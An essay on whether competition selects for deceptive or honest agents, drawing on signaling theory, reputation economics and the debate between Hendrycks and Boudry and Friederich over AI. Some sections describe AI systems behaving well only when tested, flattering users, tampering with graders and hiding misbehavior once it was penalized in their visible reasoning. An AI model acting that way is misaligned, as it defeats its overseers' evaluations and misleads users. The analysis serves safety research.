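# Whether competition favors deceptive agents or honest ones: evidence from biology, markets and AI

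## The argument that competition breeds deception, and the reply

Evolutionary biologists, economists and AI researchers all ask whether deceptive or honest agents come to predominate when agents compete. An agent here is anything that acts on its own account, whether an animal, a trader, a firm or an AI system. A trader who lies may take business from an honest one, but a trader everybody trusts may win customers the liar never meets. Since 2023 the question has extended to AI systems, because they now negotiate, buy, sell and give advice on people's behalf, and compete with one another for users. Some writers expect this competition to spread systems that deceive. Others answer that people choose which systems to keep, and will keep the ones they can trust.

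### Six terms

Selection happens when some variants are copied, bought, kept or further trained more often than others because of their traits. A supermarket that reorders the jams people buy and drops the rest is selecting among jams. Fitness is how well a variant does under selection, measured in offspring, profit, market share or continued use. A jam's fitness is how often the supermarket reorders it, which good fruit or a pretty label can increase.

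A signal is an act or trait that changes a receiver's behavior and exists because it has that effect. A car's indicator light is a signal. Engine noise also alerts pedestrians, but it isn't a signal because nobody makes engines noisy for that purpose. Deception means sending a signal that leads a receiver to a false belief or a wrong response, to the sender's benefit. For example, a homeowner who mounts an empty alarm box on the wall deceives burglars. The definition doesn't require conscious intent, so we can ask whether an AI system deceives without first settling whether it means to.

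A signal is honest if it is accurate often enough for receivers to gain by responding to it, though it may still be wrong quite often. A smoke detector that goes off for burnt toast most weeks is still honest if the residents do better by checking than by ignoring it. Frequency dependence means that a strategy's fitness changes with how common the strategy is. For example, an empty alarm box on a house deters burglars while most boxes are real. Once half the houses on a street have empty boxes, burglars ignore them all, and the houses with real alarms lose the deterrent too.

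### Hendrycks's argument

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that competition among AI systems would favor deceptive ones. He started from three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set for natural selection: individuals vary, later individuals resemble earlier ones, and some variants leave more copies than others. These conditions don't require genes, and Hendrycks argued that AI systems meet all three. The systems differ in their goals and planning ability. Developers build new versions from old ones and imitate their rivals' successes. Accurate, cheap and efficient systems spread.

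Competition then determines which agents spread. Companies and armed forces adopt whatever works best, because a competitor will if they do not, and they gradually hand over decisions. At first people check the output carefully, but after months without a correction they drop the checks to save money. They also loosen the rules. Hendrycks compares an agent ordered never to break the law with one ordered not to get caught breaking it. The second may obey the law nearly all the time, but it can break the law when it would benefit from doing so and go undetected. It therefore does better on average, and other firms imitate the firm that runs it. Hendrycks concludes that the agents corporations and governments adopt "will tend to be deceptive, power-seeking, and follow weak moral constraints".

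Hendrycks describes several ways deception can arise. People may adopt a system because it seems useful, whether or not it is. Trainers reward answers they believe are true, including mistaken ones, so the system learns to tell people what they want to hear (sycophancy). Tests can also reward deception. Volkswagen fitted cars with software that cut emissions during the official test and let them rise on the road, so the US government rewarded engines for passing the test when it meant to reward clean ones. An AI system that can recognize a test could also behave better during it. Hendrycks doesn't expect punishment to remove deceptive tendencies. Human societies have punished cheats for thousands of generations, and the inclination to cheat survives because people who have it behave well when others are watching. Even a working lie detector would miss a system that sincerely overrates its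 own plans.

Hendrycks proposes several imperfect safeguards, expecting that one will usually catch what another misses. Developers can choose training objectives more carefully, build tools that inspect a network for concealed plans, and add an artificial conscience, a separate module that screens out unacceptable actions before the agent takes them. Cooperating AI systems could band together against any that defect, and governments could regulate AI as they regulate aviation. Because competition drives the whole process, he also urges companies and states to cooperate in reducing it.

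He considers the objection that a good reputation is worth having, and grants that reputation sustains cooperation among people. But he expects it to restrain AI systems in their dealings with humans only while humans have something to offer in return. Reputation could still do a lot to restrain them under that condition, since for now people pay for these systems and decide which of them to run. The step about options also looks weaker than it did at first. An extra option cannot hurt an agent if nobody knows about it, but partners who can tell which agents are free to cheat may take their business to one that is not.

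### The domestication reply

The philosophers Maarten Boudry (Ghent University) and Simon Friederich (University of Groningen) reply directly to Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine?*. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions but argue that little follows from this. Dog breeding also meets them, since puppies vary, they take after their parents, and some dogs leave far more descendants than others. Yet many breeds are meek and obedient because people kill aggressive dogs or stop them from breeding. Selection tends to produce selfish creatures when no one directs it. In their view, Hendrycks starts from a minimal definition that covers both breeding and natural selection, then draws a conclusion that only natural selection supports.

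They borrow a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who classifies evolving populations by how closely they fit the textbook Darwinian case. AI fits it loosely because firms copy features across lineages, engineers redesign systems in large leaps, and, most important, people with some foresight decide which systems to develop, approve and release. The usual biological test of domestication is whether humans control reproduction, and by that test AI was still domesticated when they wrote. They add that "domesticated" does not mean safe. Breeders have produced fighting dogs, and an army could select AI for lethality.

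Boudry and Friederich point to aviation to argue that market competition need not overwhelm the breeders' intentions. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety and regulators insist on it. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. The example is good but limited, because a plane crash is very public, whereas buyers cannot punish a lie they do not notice. Boudry and Friederich concede that the opacity of AI systems sets them apart from aircraft, but they do not think it makes selection blind.

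Boudry and Friederich's answer on deception is narrower than it may seem. They reply that a system clever enough to work out what its breeders want, and to feign it, must already be selfish, so the scenario may assume the selfishness it is meant to explain. They add that selection could build up selfishness only if each generation were slightly worse than the last and developers did not select against the change, and they have seen no compelling reason to expect this. The charge of circularity has force against scenarios in which a machine plans to deceive, but little against deception as defined above, which requires no plan. If customers prefer the version that flatters them, flattery spreads even if nobody wanted it to. The point about developers stands, but it is a claim about how well they detect deception, which argument alone cannot settle.

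*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), a later paper on the same side of the dispute, reaches a conclusion close to this worry. It agrees that nothing in AI's selection favors a drive to dominate, since people select AI for satisfying their desires, and infers that AI will be submissive or sycophantic. Hendrycks also predicted sycophancy. A docile AI isn't necessarily honest, so people who select AI for being pleasant may get AI that is pleasant but deceptive.

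Boudry and Friederich concede that Hendrycks's forecast could come true if AI systems began to copy themselves without human supervision, as computer viruses do, and to compete for computing time and money. They compare this to domestic animals that escape, choose their own mates and go feral, so that blind selection takes over again. Superintelligent systems in that condition, they say, would be a grave danger. They also think it plausible that such systems would plan their own evolution, in which case selection would still not be blind. The exchange seems to have changed both men's views. In *The Selfish Machine*, a plain-language account of the paper, Boudry (2025) reports that he now takes evolutionary scenarios more seriously and that Friederich worries about them less, but still worries about other routes to disaster.

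### Cowen's objection and two models

In April 2023, the economist Tyler Cowen objected in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* that Hendrycks offered a string of verbal arguments on a subject for which biology and economics have many models. Cowen wanted any model to include people's tendency to copy and recommend the AI systems that please them, and said he does not look for ruthless assistants himself. He also wanted it to include principal-agent contracts, which give a worker reasons to do what the employer wants. If AI systems shirked altogether, he added, people might stop investing in them.

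The complaint is fair. Hendrycks and his critics agree about many of the forces at work but disagree about their size, and that kind of disagreement is hard to settle with verbal arguments. At least two formal models have since appeared, and the results of both depend heavily on how people conduct evaluations.

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models AI systems that design their own successors while humans decide how much computing power each one gets. If that share increases with real capability and, separately, with skill at fooling the human evaluators, then in the long run both traits rise to the highest level the lineage can reach. The result assumes that fitness has a ceiling and that every system has some chance of leaving a permanent copy of itself. It follows fairly directly from the premise that deception adds to fitness, and the model includes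 no separate penalty for a system that gets caught. Harris's practical suggestion, to allocate computing power by objective performance on tasks without human judgment, is more useful. Systems would then gain nothing by fooling evaluators, though they might still game the tasks.

In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao of MIT model the choosy humans Cowen describes. In their model, helping people slows an AI system's growth. Helpfulness spreads only if people direct their support, such as repairs after a failure, toward helpful systems more accurately than chance would. Benefits that reach every system equally don't make helpfulness spread, because unhelpful systems gain from them too. But telling helpful systems from unhelpful ones takes effort, and where everyone enjoys the results, people who make the effort lose ground to people who leave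 it to others. People may therefore stop checking AI systems, like dog breeders, in Boudry and Friederich's comparison, who no longer inspect their dogs.

Lo and Zhao's analysis of punishment bears most directly on deception. In their worked example, four kinds of system compete. The first ignores human interests. The second complies with them and gives up 10 percent of its growth to do so. The third gives up 15 percent to look compliant, and the fourth gives up 20 percent to escape human control. Evaluators cut the growth of any system they judge to be an offender, but they misjudge the first two kinds one time in ten and never catch the pretender. Compliant systems grow fastest only when the penalty is between about 12 and 56 percent of growth. At 10 percent, systems that ignore human interests grow fastest. At 90 percent, pretenders do, because compliant systems are sometimes penalized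 by mistake and pretenders never are.

These figures are illustrative and depend heavily on the assumption that pretense never fails, but the structure behind them is informative. The upper limit would disappear if evaluators never punished a compliant system by mistake, and no penalty would help if pretending were easier than complying. Lo and Zhao cite a precedent for the perverse case. When developers penalized misbehavior that was visible in models' written reasoning, strong pressure led the models to hide the misbehavior and continue it.

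### Deceiving customers, rivals and developers

An AI system can deceive the customer it serves, a rival it deals with or the developer who trains it. Much of the dispute combines these kinds of deception, although selection may affect them differently. The effect depends largely on whether the victim of the lie also does the selecting.

The optimists' strongest argument is that customers can drop a system they catch lying. But customers choose on impressions, so a lie that pleases them and is never discovered raises the system's fitness. Cowen's point that people copy what pleases them can therefore favor deceptive systems as well as honest ones. *Evolving Deception* (2026) offers some experimental support for the more pessimistic view, as competing language-model agents drifted toward deception even where honest strategies remained viable.

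A rival has no say in which system its opponent buys. If a negotiating agent bluffs the other side into a better price, its owner gains and may want more bluffing, so here the foresighted breeder favors deception. In Boudry's military version of the point, a state may well want killer robots, but not ones that turn on their makers. The rival can refuse to deal again or warn others, but this works only where the parties meet more than once or talk to one another.

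Developers have the most power over which systems exist and a clear interest in detecting deception. But they select systems by test results, so a system can be selected by fooling the test. Lo and Zhao cite a capability evaluation at OpenAI in 2026 in which roughly 1,200 agents directed much of their activity toward understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. A market might therefore reward agents for bluffing rivals and punish them for lying to customers, but not penalize them for deceiving developers. It is also unclear whether a system would keep these habits separate, since a model that learns to bluff suppliers may come to bluff its owner.

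### Gain, detection and cost

Whoever the target is, whether deception spreads depends largely on three quantities: how much a lie gains, how likely it is to be discovered, and how much the liar then loses. Hendrycks expects the gains to be large and detection poor, while Boudry and Friederich expect developers to notice the deception and end the product line. In a single case, some of these quantities can favor deception while others discourage it. A restaurant beside a tourist attraction earns little from each lie about the freshness of its fish, but its customers rarely find out and would not have come back anyway, so it loses almost nothing if they do. A steel supplier who lies to a manufacturer about strength may earn far more from a single lie, but stands to lose the whole account if a beam fails. Theorists of reputation combine the three quantities into a condition for when honesty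 is more advantageous than deception.

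## Theory: what makes a signal believable

### Signals that anyone can send

Gain, detection and cost also determine whether a receiver should believe a stranger who has no record. The economist George Akerlof showed in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) how a market can fail when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. Suppose half the used cars in a town are sound and worth $10,000, and half are lemons worth $4,000. A buyer who can't tell them apart will pay at most the average, $7,000. If the owners of sound cars won't sell for less than $8,000, they withdraw. Buyers then know that every car still on sale is a lemon, and offer $4,000. With many grades of car, the best leave first. This lowers the average value of the cars still on sale, and so the price buyers will pay, which drives out the next best. The market may shrink to the worst cars.

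The owner of a bad car can describe it in the same words as the owner of a good one. If buyers paid more for cars described as "excellent", every seller would use the word, because it costs nothing, and the average "excellent" car would be no better than the average car for sale. Economists call free, unverifiable messages cheap talk. Such messages work well enough when both sides want the same thing, as when a driver tells a passenger which exit to take. But when every seller wants to look good, buyers should ignore any claim that a bad seller could make as easily as a good one.

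### Spence's condition

Michael Spence proposed a solution in 1973, using the job market as his example. Employers can't observe how able an applicant is, but they can see a degree. In Spence's model, education doesn't make workers more productive, but employers can still rely on a degree as a sign of ability if able students need less time and effort to earn one than weak students do.

Suppose a degree raises pay by 4 units, and earning it costs an able student 2 and a weak student 6. The able student gains 2 by enrolling and the weak student would lose 2, so only able students enroll, and employers are right to pay graduates more. The degree sorts the students because the extra pay is more than the able student's cost and less than the weak student's. If the weak student's cost fell to 3, both would enroll and employers could no longer use the degree to tell them apart. If the able student's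 cost rose to 5, neither would enroll, so a high cost alone isn't enough. A receiver should therefore compare what a sender without the signaled quality would lose by sending the signal with what that sender would gain.

### The handicap controversy

In 1975 the Israeli biologist Amotz Zahavi raised the same problem about peacocks. He asked why a peahen should trust a long tail, when a weak male would also gain by growing one. He proposed that the tail tests a male's strength by making survival harder, so a male that has grown one and is still alive must be strong. Zahavi called such traits handicaps. He later extended the idea to all signals, arguing that waste makes them reliable because only individuals with plenty can bear the loss.

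The first models of Zahavi's handicap principle did not support it. *The Handicap Principle* (Penn and Számadó, 2019), a critical history of the idea, describes three of them. John Maynard Smith had pointed out that a choosy female's offspring inherit the burden along with their father's good genes, so she might gain nothing by choosing. The models supported this objection, and the idea failed even in a version where daughters did not develop the burdensome ornament. Richard Dawkins objected that if females preferred burdens for their own sake, selection should produce males with one leg and one eye.

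In a two-page letter of 1977, Zahavi suggested instead that males might adjust their ornaments to their condition, because an ornament of a given size burdens a weak male more than a strong one. This is close to Spence's condition, and Alan Grafen turned it into a mathematical model in 1990. In the model, each male chooses how much to invest in his signal, and females infer his quality from it. Grafen found an equilibrium, a state in which neither side can do better by changing its behavior alone, where better males signaled more, females judged them correctly, and the signals were a burden to the males. Grafen declared that the model vindicated Zahavi, and most biologists agreed. Penn and Számadó argue that it vindicated only the letter of 1977. Grafen's males grow long tails despite the burden, and invest no more in them than the extra matings make up for.

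Maynard Smith gave the argument its simplest form in 1991 with the Sir Philip Sidney game, named after the Elizabethan poet who, according to legend, gave his water to another wounded soldier. A parent has food that it can keep or give to its child, and only the child knows whether it is needy or healthy. *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories* (Kane and Zollman, 2015) sets out the payoffs. A needy child loses *a* if it goes without the food, and a healthy child loses a smaller amount, *b*. The parent loses *d* if it gives the food away. The child loses *c* if it sends a signal, whatever its state. Because the parent and child are related, each counts a fraction *k* of the other's gains and losses as its own.

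Honest signaling then needs two conditions. The parent must want to feed a needy child but not a healthy one, so *a* ≥ *d*/*k* ≥ *b*. The signal must also be worth sending for a needy child but not for a healthy one, so *a* ≥ *c* + *kd* ≥ *b*. Suppose the food is worth 0.8 to a needy child and 0.3 to a healthy one, the parent loses 0.3 by giving it up, and *k* is one half. After subtracting half the parent's loss, a needy child gains 0.65 from the food and a healthy child gains 0.15. If the signal costs between 0.15 and 0.65, only the needy child gains enough to send it. The signal is honest because the children's gains differ, since its cost would be the same for both. But the needy child does bear that cost, which seemed to confirm that honest signals have to be costly.

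### What honest signalers have to pay

Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001), in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, disproved the general claim with a simple example. Suppose a signal is harmless to the sender up to its true quality, and any exaggeration is fatal. Every sender then signals its true quality and comes to no harm, because the threat of the penalty is enough to keep it honest. They also proved that less drastic penalties work if they rise steeply just beyond the honest level.

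Lachmann and colleagues compare peacocks with sparrows, whose black bibs are the standard, though disputed, example of a signal that takes almost no resources to produce. Birds with dominant-looking bibs win more contests, but other sparrows attack those whose bibs overstate their strength, which deters weak birds from growing them. A sparrow can check a rival's strength by starting a fight. A peahen has no such check, since the quality of a male's genes shows only later, in her offspring. Lachmann and colleagues therefore expect signals to take few resources where interests coincide or where receivers can verify the claim, and more elsewhere. A drawback of punishment by receivers is that honest birds also get into fights if their rivals misread the bibs.

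Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, generalized the result. In their model a signaler asks for an amount *z* of something the receiver holds, and *ẑ* is the amount the receiver would choose to give if it knew the truth. Where benefits and costs simply add up, their result amounts to saying that the signaler's fitness near *ẑ* is

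B(*ẑ*) + D − ε(*z* − *ẑ*)²

B(*ẑ*) is the benefit of receiving *ẑ*, and D is the honest signal's effect on the signaler's fitness. The last term, in which ε is any positive number, is the loss from asking for more or less than the honest amount. Only this loss makes honesty stable. D doesn't affect which request is best, so an honest signal can reduce the signaler's fitness, leave it unchanged or even increase it. For example, a fit person who runs to work enjoys the run and shows that she is fit, while an unfit colleague would arrive exhausted. The algebra is messier when benefits and costs are multiplied together, but honest signals can still leave fitness unchanged or increase it.

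Critics argue that Grafen's model produced costly signals because it also assumed that larger signals always cost more and that the poorest male sends no signal and bears no cost. Together, these assumptions rule out cost-free signals from the start. Some evidence fits the critics' view. Számadó and colleagues cite studies in which long trains did not hinder peacocks' movement, and males with longer trains took off faster. *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* (Számadó, Samu and Takács, 2022) compared the rival explanations in an experiment with people and concluded in favor of trade-offs.

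Honesty therefore requires that exaggerating slightly more would harm the sender more than it helps. Honest senders themselves may lose little or nothing by signaling. In Spence's model, for example, if the able student enjoyed university so much that it cost her nothing, the degree would still set her apart from the weak student, for whom it would cost 6.

Grafen and his colleagues have accepted much of this. In *A general model of biological signals, from cues to handicaps*, Biernaskie, Perry and Grafen (2018) agree that honest signals can burden the signaler very little, but they explain these signals and burdensome ones with a single theory. They start from a trait that is useful apart from signaling, such as a bird's tail, and suppose that better males fly best with longer tails. A poor male that copies a good male's tail then flies badly. If the best length for flying rises steeply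 with quality, copying impairs flight so much that good males hardly need to exaggerate. If it rises slowly, copying does little harm, and good males grow much longer tails to stand apart. Other things equal, halving the slope roughly doubles the exaggeration among the best males. The peacock would be at the high end of this scale of exaggeration, and birds with drab signals that burden them little would be at the low end.

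Számadó and colleagues reply that the scale should extend past zero to include signals that benefit the sender. Fromhage and Henshaw (2022), in *The balance model of honest sexual signaling*, propose dropping the handicap metaphor. They treat a large ornament as part of a balanced investment in mating and survival, and a stronger male can invest more in both. Much of the remaining disagreement is about the word "handicap" and how much credit Zahavi deserves. Both camps agree that for a signal to be believable, faking it must harm the sender more than it helps, and this principle is enough for a buyer deciding whom to trust.

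### When some signalers lie

Perfect honesty may be too strict a standard. *Dishonesty and the handicap principle* (1993) concluded that signals will almost never meet it. In 2013 Kevin Zollman, Carl Bergstrom and Simon Huttegger described a stable state between perfect honesty and signals that carry no information. In Quanta Magazine's (2013) account, every strong peacock grows a long tail, and so do some weak ones. A peacock with a long tail is therefore more likely to be strong, but it may be weak.

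The Sir Philip Sidney game shows how such a state can persist. In the example above, the signal had to cost at least 0.15 to deter healthy children. Suppose it costs only 0.1. If all children were honest, parents would feed every child that signaled, and healthy children would start to signal too. If all children signaled, the signal would carry no information, and if needy children were fairly rare, parents would stop responding. The balance point is between these extremes, where only some healthy children signal.

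Suppose three children in nine are needy. At the balance point, all three signal, two of the six healthy children also signal, and parents feed a signaling child two times in three. Two signals in five are false, but a signal still raises the chance that a child is needy from 33 to 60 percent, and a silent child is never needy. Lying doesn't spread further because a healthy child that signals gains 0.15 two times in three, an average of 0.1, which is exactly what it loses by signaling. Needy children benefit, but parents do no better by responding to signals than by ignoring them.

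Lies succeed only while they are rare, an example of frequency dependence. In Kane and Zollman's model, populations near the balance point circle around it, so the share of liars rises and falls.

Kane and Zollman also asked which outcome evolution is likely to reach. They gave children both a high-cost signal and a low-cost one, drew 1,000 random versions of the game, and simulated evolution from many starting populations in each. The partly honest outcome was more likely than the fully honest one in the great majority of games, and the fully honest one did better only where both signals had very low costs. Wagner, in *The Dynamics of Costly Signaling*, reports a similar pattern for Spence's education game, where full sorting seldom emerges and partly informative mixtures are important. Kane and Zollman's simulations leave out mutation and chance and allow only two states of need, so they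 are a poor guide to how much lying to expect in any real population. But they are evidence that competition can leave a steady minority of liars, as seems to happen among crabs and shrimps that bluff, instead of ending with only honest agents or only deceptive ones.

### AI agents that advertise to one another

Akerlof's problem also arises among AI agents, which have begun to hire one another for parts of a task. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) analyzes the problem in open networks of these agents. An agent that offers its services through a standard such as the Model Context Protocol or Agent2Agent publishes a list of its skills and instructions for calling them, but the listing has no field for how often the agent gets the work right. In Mittal's example, an agent reviewing a contract hires another to summarize the indemnification clauses. The second agent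 runs on a cheaper model and writes a fluent summary that mixes up which party indemnifies which. The first agent copies the error into the final document. A careful agent would have published the same listing, so it earns nothing extra for its care.

Mittal restates Spence's condition for these networks. A credential costs a reliable agent *c*ₕ and an unreliable agent *c*ₕ + *c*, and an unreliable agent gains *g* by passing for a reliable one. The credential separates reliable agents from unreliable ones if *c*ₕ ≤ *g* < *c*ₕ + *c*. The degree that cost 2 or 6 and was worth 4 meets this condition, with *c*ₕ = 2, *c* = 4 and *g* = 4.

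In a small simulation, agents choose whether to pay to succeed 92 percent of the time instead of 55 percent. Half of them pay at the start. Without a credential, claims are free, and almost no agents still pay after a few rounds. With a credential that costs one and a half times as much to fake as the faker gains, the share that pays settles at 58 percent. Mittal chose all the numbers and no language model takes part, so the simulation confirms the arithmetic but doesn't measure any real market.

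The credentials Mittal describes are tests. Before handing over the real work, a caller can give the agent a task whose answer the caller already knows. An outside evaluator can run a public benchmark and publish a signed record that anyone can check by rerunning the benchmark. An incompetent agent finds such tests hard because it lacks the skill. Mittal is mainly concerned with incompetent agents that sincerely overrate themselves.

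Honesty is harder to certify than competence. A deceptive agent may be just as able as an honest one, and if it can recognize a test, it can behave well during it. It then gives up almost nothing extra to pass, so in Mittal's terms *c* is close to zero. The test separates honest agents from deceptive ones only if they can't tell it from ordinary work. A deceptive agent would then have to behave well all the time to be sure of passing, and would lose whatever it hoped to gain by deceiving.

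### Three signals of trustworthiness

An agent's statement that it is honest fails Spence's condition, because a developer can train any model to say so and a deceptive agent can say it as easily as an honest one. More specific statements can be more believable. "I earn no commission on this sale" resembles the sparrow's bib, since the customer can check it and punish a lie. An agent could also back its statement with a bond or with source code that others can read, but then others would believe it because of the bond or the code.

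A developer that publishes an unfavorable test result will lose some buyers. Zahavi thought that animals gain credibility in this way, by evolving signals that draw attention to their own defects. But the admission may not distinguish careful developers from careless ones if developers choose which result to publish. Suppose that publishing everything costs a careful developer 2 in lost sales, because buyers see a few failures, and costs a careless one 6, because they see many. If the resulting trust is worth 4 in sales, only the careful developer will publish. But a developer who is free to choose can run twenty tests and publish only the mildest failure. That might cost either developer 2, so even the careless one would come out ahead if it earned the same trust. One unfavorable result is therefore weak evidence of candor. A full set of results is much better evidence if buyers knew beforehand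 which tests the developer would run, so that they can treat a missing result as a bad one, and if outsiders can repeat the tests.

The third signal is a costly delay. Suppose a developer announces that it will start training its next model six weeks late and spend the time making it safer.

A delay is better evidence than a statement because it gives a company's rivals time to catch up. But six weeks of lost sales cost a cynical company about as much as a sincere one. Any difference is in what they get in return, as with the two children in the Sir Philip Sidney game. A developer that wants safer systems gets six weeks of work it values, while one that wants only market share gets nothing except the public's trust. The delay distinguishes them if that trust is worth less to the cynical developer than the delay costs.

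A six-week delay may be too short to be a believable signal of restraint. If the developer's other research continues, it may fall behind very little, while the goodwill of customers and regulators could be very valuable. Outsiders would also find it hard to tell whether the developer could have started on time anyway. Announcing such a delay is some evidence of restraint, but a company that cared only about its image might do the same.

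A developer could instead promise not to release a new model until its filters against misuse are good enough. This comes closer to meeting Spence's condition, because a company with worse filters should have to wait longer and lose more sales. It works only if outsiders can test the filters, because a company that judges its own filters can end the wait whenever it becomes expensive.

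## Theory: when a good name is worth keeping

Customers who already know a seller can judge it by its record instead of relying on signals, as they must with a stranger. If a good record brings in future business, the seller risks losing that business by lying. Whether that risk is enough to keep it honest depends on how much it would gain by lying, how likely it is to be caught, and how much it would then lose.

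### The payoff condition

Suppose an agent makes one sale per period. An honest sale earns *h*, and a lie adds *g*. Customers discover a lie with probability *p*, and once they do, nobody buys from the agent again. The agent gives next period's earnings a weight *d* between 0 and 1, because it values later money less and may not be in business by then.

An agent that is always honest expects future sales worth *dh* + *d*²*h* + *d*³*h* and so on, which adds up to *dh*/(1 − *d*). A lie gains *g* for certain and loses this sum with probability *p*. Honesty therefore pays when *g* ≤ *p* × *dh*/(1 − *d*), or

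*g*/*h* ≤ *dp*/(1 − *d*)

With *d* = 0.9, future sales are worth as much to the agent as nine honest sales today. If customers discover one lie in five (*p* = 0.2), the limit is 1.8, so the agent stays honest unless a lie adds more than 1.8 times the profit on an honest sale. If they discover one in fifty (*p* = 0.02), the limit falls to 0.18, and a lie that adds a fifth to the profit is worth telling. Patience can make up for poor detection, since an agent with *d* = 0.99 has a limit of 1.98 even when customers discover only one lie in fifty. But if they never discover the lie, as with flattery they enjoy, the limit is zero however patient the agent is.

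The condition applies to each sale separately. An agent that earns $10 a sale, with *d* = 0.9 and *p* = 0.2, will pass up any lie worth less than $18. If a customer then trusts it with a deal where a lie would earn it $500, years of honest $10 sales give the customer little protection.

### Starting again under a new name

So far a caught cheat has been out of business for good. In practice it may be able to open a new account and carry on. Call what it loses by starting again with no record the newcomer cost, *F*. This includes any registration fee and the worse terms that newcomers get. A caught cheat now loses *F* in the next period instead of all its future trade, so honesty pays only when

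*g* ≤ *dpF*

The profit on honest sales, *h*, no longer appears in the formula, because the cheat keeps its future sales whether or not customers catch it. In the $10 example, a newcomer cost of $5 deters only lies worth up to 90 cents. Bringing that limit back to $18 would take a newcomer cost of $100, the full value of staying in business. Raising *F* further would make no difference, since a caught cheat would quit instead of paying.

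*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models how a community is affected when its members can change their names freely. Players meet in random pairs each period. Two cooperators get 1 each, a player who cheats a cooperator gets 2 and leaves the victim with −1, and two cheats get 0 each. Some players leave after each period and newcomers replace them. Everyone can see the full history of every name.

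If players can't change names, they can welcome newcomers and punish only known cheats, and nearly everyone cooperates. But a cheat who can get a new name for free comes back as a newcomer. If the players threatened to stop cooperating altogether after a single offense, one malicious player, or one person who hit the wrong key, would ruin the community. A system of dues can survive, in which veterans cheat some of the newcomers they meet, and newcomers put up with it in order to become veterans. If a tenth of the players leave each period, veterans in the model cheat about 58 percent of the newcomers they meet, and the community loses about 5 percent of the value of full cooperation. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other equilibrium does noticeably better in a large population where people sometimes make mistakes.

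Honest newcomers thus suffer because others might cheat. Friedman and Resnick mention a girl calling herself Kim who deceived an online support group for parents of premature babies for months. The group then began to check that new members were parents of premature babies, and the suspicion put some of them off.

An entry fee could replace the dues, but a fee high enough to deter rich cheats would keep poor honest people out. Friedman and Resnick preferred to have an intermediary issue each person a single name for life within each market or forum. Encryption would prevent even the intermediary from learning which name belonged to whom. Members would distrust anyone without such a name.

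### Agents that can be copied

Renaming is especially easy for AI agents, because an operator can run the same model under a new account within minutes, with all its skills intact. Where registration is free, *F* consists almost entirely of the bad terms that newcomers get, so customers have good reason to give bad terms to all new agents, including honest ones. A name for life would help only if it belonged to the person or company operating the agent, because an operator can make a thousand copies of a model more easily than it can acquire a thousand legal identities.

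Copying can also make a reputation more effective. Suppose 50 copies of an agent trade under one developer's name, and customers abandon all of them if they catch any one lying. Each lie still has only a 2 percent chance of discovery. But if all 50 copies lie in a given period, customers have about a 64 percent chance of catching at least one, provided the discoveries are independent. With *d* = 0.9, the limit on *g*/*h* rises from 0.18 to about 5.7. So copying helps honest agents if the copies share a record, but it helps liars if each copy has its own. However, the developer can put a different model behind a shared name, and customers may go on trusting the new model because of the old one's record.

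### Why honest sellers need a premium

The first payoff condition also fails if honest sales earn no extra profit. In a textbook competitive market, rivals push the price down to the cost of production, which counts a normal return on the owner's money. Then *h* is zero, and a seller loses nothing when its customers leave.

*The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) models a market with assumptions that favor the customer. Buyers share information at no cost, so a firm that cheats one of them loses them all, and it can't return to the industry under a new name. Even so, firms always cheat at the competitive price. Buyers expect this, so they pay only for the lowest quality and get it. Sellers have a reason to supply better quality only if the price includes a reputation premium, extra income that they would lose by cheating. Klein and Leffler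 credit the idea to Adam Smith, who observed in 1776 that goldsmiths and jewelers earned more than other equally skilled workers because customers had to trust them with precious materials.

Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, calculated how large the premium must be. If a good product costs *c* to make, the worst product a seller can pass off costs *c*₀, and the interest rate per period is *r*, then the price has to be

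*c* + *r*(*c* − *c*₀)

Suppose a good coat costs $100 to make, a bad one costs $60, and the interest rate is 10 percent. The price must be $104 to remove the gain from cheating. A seller that cheats saves $40 once but loses $4 of profit in every later period, which at 10 percent interest is also worth $40.

The $4 premium repays an investment. Buyers won't pay a newcomer more than $60, so it has to sell its first good coat at a $40 loss. A cheat that came back under a new name would have to make that investment again, losing $40 in its first period instead of earning $4. That $44 difference, discounted by one period, equals the $40 it gained by cheating. So even a seller that can change its name freely may stay honest if buyers refuse to pay newcomers full price.

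The premium grows as detection gets worse. If buyers notice a bad coat only one time in five, Shapiro's analysis gives a premium of $20. If they noticed only one time in fifty, it would be $200, and few people would pay $300 for a coat that costs $100 to make. A minimum quality standard reduces the premium. If the worst coat a seller could legally offer cost $80 to make, cheating would save only $20, and in the original example a premium of $2 would be enough.

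A premium could also fail to keep software agents honest, because a cheat earns it too on everything it sells before customers find out. Klein and Leffler found that a high enough price makes honesty more profitable than cheating, as long as cheating firms don't expand their sales too much. At 5 percent interest, the extra sales have to be less than 20 times what the firm would sell honestly. A bakery is unlikely to exceed that limit, but an AI agent might take on a hundred times as many customers before the first complaint, and then a higher price would only make cheating more attractive. A marketplace could deal with this by limiting how fast an agent can add customers.

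### How a small chance of honesty disciplines the dishonest

All of this assumes that customers expect a seller who lied before to lie again. The economist Reinhard Selten showed that this expectation is hard to justify when trade has a known end. In his example, a chain store has branches in 20 towns, and a rival in each town decides in turn whether to open a shop. A price war would cost the chain more than sharing the town, but it might deter later rivals. In the last town there are no later rivals to deter, so the chain won't fight, and the rival knows it. A price war in the nineteenth town therefore can't deter the rival in the twentieth, so the chain won't fight there either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first. It also applies to a seller who has 20 sales left and whose only reason to be honest is its reputation.

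Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, avoided the paradox by assuming that rivals see a small chance that the chain enjoys price wars. A chain that doesn't enjoy them then has a reason to fight early on, because giving in once would reveal that it doesn't. If rivals put the chance at 10 percent, and each stands to gain as much from a peaceful entry as it would lose in a price war, they stay out of all but the last three towns, however many towns there are. At 1 percent, they stay out of all but the last six.

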